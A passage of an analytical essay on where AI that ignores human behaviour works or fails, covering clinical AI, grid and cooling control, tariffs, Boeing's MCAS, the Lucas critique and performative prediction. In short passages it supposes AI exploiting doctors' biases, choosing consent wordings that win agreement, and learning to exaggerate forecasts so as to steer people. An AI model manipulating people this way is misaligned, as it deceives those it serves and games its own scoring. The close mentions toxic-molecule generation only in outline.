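Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals, because 12 of the 40 test cases had wrong suggestions, far more than a real system would produce. In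 another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

An AI blind to people could not predict that an irrelevant but plausible citation would lead a doctor to drop the right answer. A good model of doctors would let the AI predict this mistake, but the AI might also exploit that weakness. A hospital can reduce both dangers by testing how doctors perform with the AI's advice, including when the advice is wrong.

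Doctors may also lose skill if they come to depend on AI. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Among colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% during the three months before the introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. However, the patients or other conditions might have changed between the two periods.

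*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while using AI but, after adjustment for differences between patients, ended up about where they had started. The Norwegian study followed the same doctors for longer, though some of the inexperienced ones did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill is still a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is not strong.

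### Health spending as a proxy for need

An AI can also misjudge patients it never talks to. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by their expected health spending, as a proxy for how much care they needed. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, and spending is easy to find in insurance records.

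But spending also depends on whether people can reach a doctor, whether they trust the doctor and how the doctor treats them. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, costs $5,000. Even if the algorithm forecasts both costs perfectly, a program that gives extra care to everyone above $6,000 will leave out the second patient.

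The audit covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation that selected patients by how ill they were, Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on an objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. These results come from calculations on existing records and don't show how patients' health would have changed.

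The new objective removed most of the bias without modelling what patients think, so a system blind to human impact could have used it too. The people who chose the original proxy knew about unequal access to care, and a better specification corrected much of their mistake. Counting illnesses still leaves a gap, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on record.

### Parts of medicine that tolerate blindness

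Protein structure prediction is among the medical tasks that best tolerate an AI's blindness to human impact. The AI predicts the position of each atom from a sequence of amino acids, and those positions don't depend on what any patient believes. Chemists can use the structure to look for a drug, and other people can later deal with the drug's side effects, its price and whether patients take it.

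Image segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour on a scan, is nearly as tolerant. Researchers often score it by how far the AI's outline overlaps with an expert's:

overlap = 2 × shared area / (AI's area + expert's area)

If the expert marks 100 pixels, the AI marks 120 and they share 90, the Dice score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 120) = 0.82. An AI trained on experts' outlines may reproduce their habits, such as leaving a generous margin, but it doesn't need information about the reasons for them. A doctor can compare the outline with the scan before using it.

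AI can also work well at detecting disease on scans when people run the overall process. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The doctor's reaction to the AI still matters. In a small study with deliberately difficult scans, readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed them.

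Dose arithmetic can tolerate AI blindness to human impact once somebody has supplied the right numbers. A child who weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram should get 300 mg, which is 12.5 ml of a syrup containing 24 mg per millilitre. If someone enters the weight as 44 because they read it in pounds, the answer becomes 27.5 ml, but a program can catch this by checking the weight against the child's age. The program can't detect that a parent has already given the child a cold remedy containing paracetamol, so a nurse or pharmacist has to ask.

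Diagnosis falls between the tasks that can tolerate blindness to human impact and those that can't. A blind AI might diagnose well from a complete record, but a clinician has usually decided much of what belongs in that record. Choosing a treatment requires more knowledge of the patient's life, and The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

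Triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, is a poor task for a blind system when the information comes from the patient. A patient who reports "a bit of tightness" may have a pulled muscle, or a heart attack they are embarrassed to mention. The system also has to word its advice so that a reluctant person goes to hospital.

Obtaining consent is even less suitable for a blind AI, because its purpose is for the patient to understand and choose freely. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose surgery for lung cancer when they read the chances of survival rather than the equivalent chances of death. A blind AI could state both figures but couldn't tell whether the patient had understood them. An AI that could tell might learn to use whichever wording gets more patients to agree, so measuring its success by how many agree would be dangerous.

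In long-term care, a blind AI can mistake the effects of a patient's behaviour for biology. Suppose a patient needs 20 units of insulin a day but takes only half of any prescribed dose, for fear of low blood sugar at work. When a prescription of 20 units doesn't work, the AI raises it to 40, of which the patient takes 20. The blood tests now look good. But if the patient later goes into hospital and a nurse gives the full 40 units, that is twice the dose they need and could be fatal. As with the two drugs compared earlier, the planner has to know how much medicine patients actually take, which here can change from week to week.

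### Whether clinicians can supply the missing knowledge

An AI that doesn't understand people can work well with a clinician who does on tasks such as outlining tumours or calculating doses, because the clinician can give the AI everything it needs and check the results. The AI handles the biology, while the clinician questions the patient, explains the options and notices when something is wrong.

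A randomised trial also suggests that doctors can use an AI without giving up their own judgement. In the trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which patients had used it, and found no sign that doctors copied its assessments. The notes could look alike even if the chatbot had changed a few important decisions, but widespread copying would probably have shown up in them.

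The arrangement works less well when the clinician also lacks the missing knowledge. The patient who halves the insulin dose may hide it from the doctor too. A doctor who sees one patient at a time also can't easily notice a fault that appears only across thousands. Sánchez gives the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have seen the bias in the spending algorithm from individual scores either, so hospitals need people who compare predictions with outcomes across all patients.

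The objection also assumes that a clinician is present. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, often with nobody to supply information the chatbot lacks. Developers could give a blind chatbot a fixed list of questions and a rule that sends anyone with certain symptoms to hospital. They would still have to watch real users to find out whether frightened people answer truthfully and go to hospital when told to.

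## Infrastructure operation and the people who run and use it

Running a power grid, water system or railway depends on people's behaviour as well as physics. Equations accurately predict the current in a cable or the pressure in a pipe, but customers decide how much electricity and water to use, and they respond to prices and rumours. Operators switch equipment to manual when they distrust an automatic setting or when a colleague is working on a pipe. In an emergency, both staff and the public may do things that would be hard to predict from records of ordinary days.

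How much an AI's blindness to people matters depends on the level of control. An inner control loop measures a quantity such as voltage, temperature or flow, compares it with a target and adjusts the equipment. If the pressure in a water main should be 4 bar and falls to 3.8, the loop speeds up a pump. For a small drop like this, it doesn't matter whether a pipe is leaking or thousands of football fans are flushing their toilets at half-time. But a supervisor, who sets the targets and deals with anything unusual, needs to know the cause. A leak may call for closing a valve, but closing one in response to half-time demand would cut off homes unnecessarily.

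### Automated cooling in data centres

AI has controlled the cooling of data centres for years. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the equipment directly.

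Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against safety limits that the operators had set. A separate control system at the data centre then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and conventional automatic rules would take over. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than was possible, giving up some savings for safety. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%.

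Later systems have also done well. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) reports a 2,000-hour test of a controller in a working data centre. The controller used 14–21% less cooling energy and never broke a safety or operating limit. Meta trains its controller in a simulator, because a system that learns by trial and error on real equipment could overheat the servers. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that a pilot at one site cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and that the method is no longer an experiment.

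The savings are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

Even so, these controllers are better evidence about blindness than most AI systems in other fields, because they learn mainly from sensor readings rather than human writing. Their data may still show traces of people's habits, such as a rise in server load every evening. But a controller needs only the load and the temperature to choose a fan speed, and the servers do not change their behaviour in response to its plan.

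Offices are harder to cool because people come and go. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two commercial sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%. A controller could handle much of the variation by reading an occupancy sensor. It would have more trouble if workers who felt cold brought in electric heaters, because further cooling would lead them to turn the heaters up.

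### A night tariff that creates a new peak

Suppose a town has 10,000 home car chargers of 7 kW each. On a typical night, 4,000 owners charge their cars for four hours each, starting at times spread evenly over ten hours. At the busiest time, 4,000 × 4/10 = 1,600 cars are charging and draw 1,600 × 7 kW = 11.2 MW. The electricity company then introduces a cheap night tariff that begins at 23:00, and the same 4,000 owners set their chargers to start then. Charging demand jumps to 4,000 × 7 kW = 28 MW, two and a half times the old peak, although the cars use no more energy than before.

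A controller with no model of customers has no basis for connecting a price with when people charge. It would forecast 11.2 MW from past nights and might have too little capacity ready. After a few nights, it could learn the new pattern from meter readings without representing its cause. But its forecast would be wrong again if the company moved the tariff's start to midnight.

Real customers behave like this. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) notes that several trials by electricity companies produced a "timer peak" at the start of the cheap period. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. The researchers randomly assigned the cars to a flat price, a reward for charging in cheap hours, or managed charging, in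 which software chose the charging times. Few neighbourhoods had enough electric cars to overload a transformer, so the researchers grouped the cars in tens and calculated what would have happened if each group had shared a transformer.

The reward reduced overloading in the expensive hours by about 70% but increased it in the cheap hours by 133%. Compared with a flat price, the average maximum demand on a transformer was 24% higher with the reward and 17% lower with managed charging. The drivers with the reward did what the price encouraged them to do, so they were not gaming the rules.

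A blind controller could run managed charging, because owners tell the software when they need their cars. The town's 4,000 cars together need 112 MWh. If every owner leaves at 07:00, spreading the charging evenly over the eight hours from 23:00 reduces the peak from 28 MW to 14 MW. The controller would not foresee that some owners might dislike handing over control. In the Alberta experiment, drivers overrode fewer than 1% of managed sessions, but 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left, compared with nine of the 70 in the reward group. Nine of the 20 left because of a fault that made Tesla owners reset their passwords.

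Regulators can also anticipate what customers will do and write a rule that a simple device can follow. The UK Government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting, unless the owner cancels the delay. In the town, this would turn an instant jump of 28 MW into a rise of about 2.8 MW a minute, which gives other equipment time to adjust. But a fixed rule can leave a closely related problem unsolved. This one would not lower the peak, because all 4,000 cars would be charging by 23:10.

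### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when engineers rely on a wrong prediction of how operators will respond. The aircraft's MCAS software, a simple automatic function and not an AI, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, a false reading from one sensor made it do this repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

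The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it at once and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the part of the tail that MCAS moved). These assumptions followed official guidance and led Boeing to classify the hazard as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for the supporting systems.

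Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake, a warning that the aircraft might stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, eventually cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have cut the power, but then had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. They later seem to have restored the power, and seconds afterwards another automatic movement pushed the nose down.

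The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and, as its chairman stressed, did not analyse the pilots' own actions. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, also found that the assumptions about crews were wrong.

Boeing's engineers did model the pilot, but as someone who diagnoses the fault quickly despite the alarms. An AI that leaves people out could easily make the same mistake in a design by treating the emergency procedure as a component that always works, much as the blind planner assumed that every patient takes the drug. It could still do part of the analysis that Boeing missed by working out which alarms a faulty sensor will trigger, since that depends on the aircraft's electronics. Engineers could then test real pilots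 with all those alarms sounding.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand rather than eliminate problems with its human operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when something abnormal happens. The operators then get less practice but must handle the hardest situations. Bainbridge therefore thought the operator's contribution might become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

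A blind AI can't judge whether the person taking over from it is ready. Suppose a controller keeps a water network stable for six hours by gradually compensating for a growing leak, then reaches its limit and hands over to the night operator. A considerate colleague would have warned the operator earlier and explained what had already failed. Designers can require a warning when the controller has used, for example, half of its spare pumping capacity, but to set that threshold they have to know how long an operator needs to work out what is happening.

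A monitoring system can also give too many warnings. If it checks 2,000 readings an hour and wrongly flags 0.5% of them, operators receive ten false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once every 30 days, they see about 7,200 false alarms for each real one and will probably start ignoring the alarms. A blind system can stay under a set limit on alarms, but people have to find out how many the operators can handle.

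Google's cooling system avoided part of this problem because conventional automatic controls took over when operators switched the AI off, so nobody had to adjust pumps by hand. A grid can use the same arrangement for voltage control, but restoring power after a large blackout still requires an experienced operator.

### Official guidance on AI in grids and water systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, including power and water plants. The guidance describes predictive models as typical near the equipment and language models as typical in business systems. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety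 decisions" in operational technology environments.

The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises operators to test an AI away from live equipment first and set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. In its cautious fictional example, an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and maintenance staff decide what to do about them.

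Language models have improved greatly since then, so the guidance may overstate how often current ones invent facts. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This risk depends less on the quality of the models, since a more reliable AI gives staff even less practice. Putting a person in the loop therefore helps only if that person regularly practices the work, for instance by running the plant without AI on some shifts or rehearsing failures in a simulator.

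There is much less public evidence on AI that directly controls a grid or water network than on AI that controls cooling. The cooling results support using AI to hold a temperature or flow within limits, but we can infer little from them about how it would manage a blackout.

### Whether hard limits can replace foresight

Defenders of blind controllers can reply that a controller with a good physical limit doesn't need foresight about people. A fuse cuts the current when it gets too high, whether the cause is a broken kettle or a new tariff. Cooling research partly supports this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. This method broke temperature limits far less often than one that only adjusted the AI's reward.

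However, some limits are easier to guarantee than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes limits on a controller's actions, which designers can enforce, from limits on future sensor readings, which the controller can only predict. Designers can guarantee that a controller will never set the cooling water below 6°C, but not that a lecture hall will stay below 25°C, because 300 people may walk in.

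A limit may also protect equipment at people's expense. If a circuit breaker in the town trips at 20 MW, it saves the transformer but may cut off power to someone who depends on a breathing machine. The electricity company can give a blind controller a list of such customers and have it reduce car charging first, but this protects only the people on the list.

Stopping everything is not always safe either. In March 2018, passengers on stranded trains near Lewisham in London climbed down onto tracks beside a live electric rail. Stopping a train keeps it from hitting another train, but the longer it stands between stations, the more likely passengers are to get out. An operator could add a rule that staff must cut the power or evacuate the train after a certain time. Choosing that time requires an estimate of how long people will wait in a cold, dark carriage with no toilet.

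Boeing's redesign of MCAS is good evidence that limits can work. The new version compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. These limits protect a crew much better, even if it is slow to recognise the fault. A system blind to human impact could enforce all of them, but Boeing added them only after two crews had responded in ways its safety analysis did not predict.

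## Policy advice and people's reactions to it

A government that raises the tax on cigarettes wants people to smoke less. Unlike a drug that cures patients whatever they believe, the tax works only if smokers react to the price. Some will quit, while others will take up vaping or buy smuggled packs. An adviser who can't predict how many will do each can't say much about whether the tax will improve anybody's health. Most taxes, subsidies and bans work this way, which makes policy advice the task that least tolerates blindness to human impact.

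A blind adviser could try to predict people's reactions from past records instead. If sales fell by 4% each time the price rose by 10%, it could predict a further 4% fall after the next 10% rise. Economists used a more sophisticated version of this method for decades and learned how it can fail.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people adjust. Economists at the time described the economy with equations of this form:

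next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, chance events, b)

Here b stands for fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, economists changed the policy in the equation and kept b the same. But b summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. For example, a household will usually spend more of a pay rise it expects to keep than of a one-off bonus. A new policy changes what people have reason to expect, so they decide differently and b changes too. A comparison that keeps b fixed is therefore invalid, even if the equations have forecast the economy very well.

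One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm pays 14% interest. Ignoring other taxes, a year's use costs 114 − 85 = $29. With a permanent 10% credit, the firm pays $90 for the machine, but the used machine is worth $76.50 a year later, because its buyers could get the credit on a new one. A year's use then costs 90 × 1.14 − 76.50 = $26.10. If everybody knows that the credit will end after a year, the used machine is worth $85, and a year's use costs $17.60. The temporary credit gives the firm a much stronger reason to buy now, because it saves $11.40 and the permanent one saves $2.90.

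Governments often want investment tax credits to be temporary, so that firms invest during a slump. Lucas considered a credit that is typically available for one year and then absent for five. At the same interest and depreciation rates, its effect was about 4.5 times what economists would predict if they treated it as permanent. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio if firms take longer than a year to adjust.

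The best-known target of the Lucas critique was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see their own prices rise but can't immediately tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. Suppose they expect 2% inflation and produce 0.5% more for each point above that. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and records of such years show a dependable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. An adviser who relied only on those records would wrongly predict a permanent gain of 1%.

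How much this matters varies. Many Keynesian economists doubted that changed expectations explained much of why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Lucas also thought the problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. If a government had changed the same tax many times, a blind system could learn how b shifted after each change without representing anybody's expectations, but it would have no such history for a country's first carbon tax.

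### French firms just below 50 employees

Firms' reactions to a legal threshold are easier to observe than their expectations. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and firms cluster just below that number. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates, from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007, that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% variable tax on labour.

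That can matter a great deal to a firm with 49 employees, even though it sounds small. Suppose that crossing the threshold adds 2.3% to the firm's whole wage bill and that all employees earn the same. The 50th employee then costs one wage plus another 0.023 × 50 = 1.15 wages, over twice as much as the 49th. The firm might pay for overtime instead, or set up a second company.

Suppose a minister wants to lower the threshold to 45, and 1,000 firms have exactly 49 employees. A blind adviser would predict that the laws will protect another 49,000 workers. If 300 of the firms shrink to 44 employees, the laws will protect only 34,300 more workers, and 1,500 people will lose their jobs. The adviser might well have detected the cluster at 49 in its data, but it has no basis for predicting a new cluster at 44 unless it represents firms as choosing their size to avoid the law.

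A rule such as "phase in costs gradually instead of at a single threshold" would help here, but people get around other laws in different ways.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Advice can change people's behaviour before any policy takes effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

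They write D(θ) for the data that appear once somebody uses a model with settings θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The model's settings appear twice because they determine both its predictions and the cases it will face. Ordinary machine learning assumes the cases stay the same whichever model people use.

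Suppose a ministry publishes a weekly forecast of the percentage of petrol stations that will run dry. Without a forecast, the average would be 10%. Drivers fill up early when they see a forecast, so the outcome averages 10 plus half the forecast. The ministry forecasts 10%, and 15% of stations run dry. It then forecasts 15%, and 17.5% run dry. When it forecasts 17.5%, 18.75% run dry. The forecasts approach 20%, where the forecast matches the outcome, since 10 + 20/2 = 20.

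Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges to a single point if

ε < γ/β

where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the petrol example it is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to 20. If drivers added 1.2 points for each point of forecast, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising until every station was dry.

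A model is performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model's risk measured on the data that model would produce. In the petrol example, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal if the forecast doesn't affect how widely the outcomes spread around their average.

A stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest average error, as in this version of a coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues. Employers see a forecast of a jobseeker's chance of finding work, and the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). A forecast of 0.75 is stable because the actual chance is then also 0.75. But a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the actual chance is then only about 0.77. Exaggerating the chance makes the outcome more certain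 and therefore easier to predict.

A stable result may not be good for anyone. When the petrol forecast settles at 20, it is accurate on average, but twice as many stations run dry as would have if the ministry had published no forecast. Even the forecaster may not benefit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Yet many learning systems reach a stable point without anyone aiming for it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for any algorithm that learns as data arrive and whose average regret, its extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

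As with the night tariff, a blind system could learn the drivers' reaction only from the records, so it would have no reason to suggest delivering more fuel before the first forecast. A country may raise its pension age only once in a generation, which leaves little chance to learn from the first mistake.

### How well AI predicts people's responses

AI systems that do model people have become much better at predicting reactions to policies, though their accuracy depends on what researchers ask them to predict. In an early test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. Commenting on a later version, published in *Nature*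 in 2026, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Such overestimates could lead a government to pay for a scheme whose real effect is too small to justify the cost.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. The models read the plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If people's yearly incomes had a standard deviation of $10,000, that would be an error of $530. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty well, with between 75% and 83% of results falling inside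 the ranges that should have contained 80%.

Vivalt's figures also give a rough idea of how much knowledge of people improves predictions. GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect, as an adviser would if it assumed that nobody reacts. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of modelling people, because GPT-6 Astra also has extensive knowledge of economics and past studies.

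Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, which change conditions for some people while the rest of the economy stays much the same. A training course may help 500 people find jobs easily, but 500,000 trainees would compete with one another, and employers might offer them less. Lucas was concerned with large adjustments like this, and Vivalt's results provide little evidence about them. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which may have made them easier to forecast.

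Predicting what people will do seems harder than predicting what they will say. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate attitudes across 62 countries. The models' simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as those of simple statistical methods fitted to the data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the statistical methods, and the largest errors were for climate action. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 among one model's simulated people, and 0.75 when that model was told to reason from a psychological theory. A government that relied on these models could easily mistake agreement with a climate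 campaign for a change in behaviour.

Simulated opinion polls have done poorly too. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Smith's companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), reports that the simulated respondents were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 US Senate races, in which simulated polls had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison.

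Some researchers simulate a whole economy to capture the adjustments that trials miss. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models play taxpayers and another model searches for good income tax rates. The taxpayers' responsiveness changes whenever the rates do, so the best rates keep changing too, much as Lucas would have predicted. The taxpayers can also vote on who sets the rates. The simulation addresses the Lucas critique only to the extent that its taxpayers adjust as real ones would. If they share the faults that Li and Ji found, the recommended rates could be precise but wrong.

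### Leaving the behaviour to somebody else

Defenders of blind systems can reply that much policy advice rests on technical calculations, which a blind system could supply while human analysts predict how people will behave. For example, a climate model can calculate the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide without data on why people emitted it. Analysts can then judge how likely emissions are to reach that amount.

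| Policy question | What a blind system can calculate | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Warming for a given path of emissions | How far the tax will cut emissions |
| Epidemic | Infections for a given rate of contact | How people will change their contacts |
| Flood barrier | Water depth for a given storm and barrier | How many people will build homes behind it |
| Pension age | Cost for given retirement dates | When people will actually retire |

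This division works well if everybody remembers that the calculation assumes people will behave in a particular way, but a change in behaviour can greatly alter the answer. Suppose each infected person infects two others. Each original case then leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases in the tenth round of infection. If people cut their contacts by 40%, each infects 1.2 others, and the figure falls to about six. Publishing the forecast of 1,024 may frighten people into staying at home, which would make the forecast wrong. A system blind to human impact could calculate both figures but couldn't determine which one the government should plan for.

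Estimates that look purely technical can also depend on how people behave. An engineer may calculate that insulation will save a house 3,000 kWh of heating a year, assuming that the rooms stay at the same temperature. If the family uses a third of the saving to keep the house warmer, energy use falls by only 2,000 kWh. The family is better off, but a climate plan based on the full 3,000 kWh will miss its target.

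The technical part is still useful, and it may make up most of the work for a flood barrier. But which policy a government should choose depends on the last column of the table.

### Using the same forecasts to steer people

An adviser that is good at predicting people's reactions can also be used to steer them. If it can rank 20 messages by how much each would raise vaccination rates, it can also rank messages by how much they would lower those rates. Bickley describes a test in the *Nature* study of whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Even a model that refuses to write such posts might help somebody choose among existing ones.

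The faults that make a model a poor policy adviser may hardly matter to a propagandist, who only has to know which message works best. GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. A health ministry needs the size too, because it has to know whether a campaign will persuade 2% of people or 4% to decide whether the campaign is worth the money.

Political campaigns could use such rankings. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters, on whom a campaign could test its messages without talking to anyone. The campaign could use these groups to find out which policy voters would like, or to find wording that gets voters to accept a policy they would otherwise reject.

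An AI adviser might steer people even if nobody asks it to. In the jobseeker example, the forecaster got a better score by exaggerating, because the exaggeration changed what employers did. A system that learns to minimise performative risk could discover this tactic by trial and error, like the program that hid the cancel button. A good model of human behaviour would help it find subtler ways to make people predictable. Developers can reduce the incentive by scoring only forecasts that nobody affected has seen, but a government can't keep most of its policies secret.

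Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses have to take citizens into their confidence, because people respond more predictably to rules they understand. When AI advises on a policy, governments could similarly publish the reactions it predicts along with the policy. A tax credit still works when firms know why the government introduced it, but a plan that relies on misleading people will often fail once they read about it. Publication wouldn't stop every form of manipulation, since a pre-ticked consent box still works on people who know why it is there.

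## Outputs whose harm lies entirely in how people use them

A list of toxic molecules is a dual-use output because it can help a chemist avoid dangerous drugs or help a poisoner choose a weapon. Unlike a refrigerant that destroys ozone or a chip that leaks passwords, the list has no defect that a better specification could have excluded. Any error that made it useless to the poisoner would also make it useless to the chemist, who needs it to be accurate.

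Producing an output that does harm only through how people use it may require no knowledge of people, so an AI blind to human impact could do it perfectly. Its blindness matters only if an AI that understood people would have refused the job or warned somebody about it.

### Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins

In 2020, organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak. Two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, wondered what their drug-design software would produce if it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they ran it overnight on a 2015 Mac. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new substances predicted to be more toxic than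 a notorious nerve agent.

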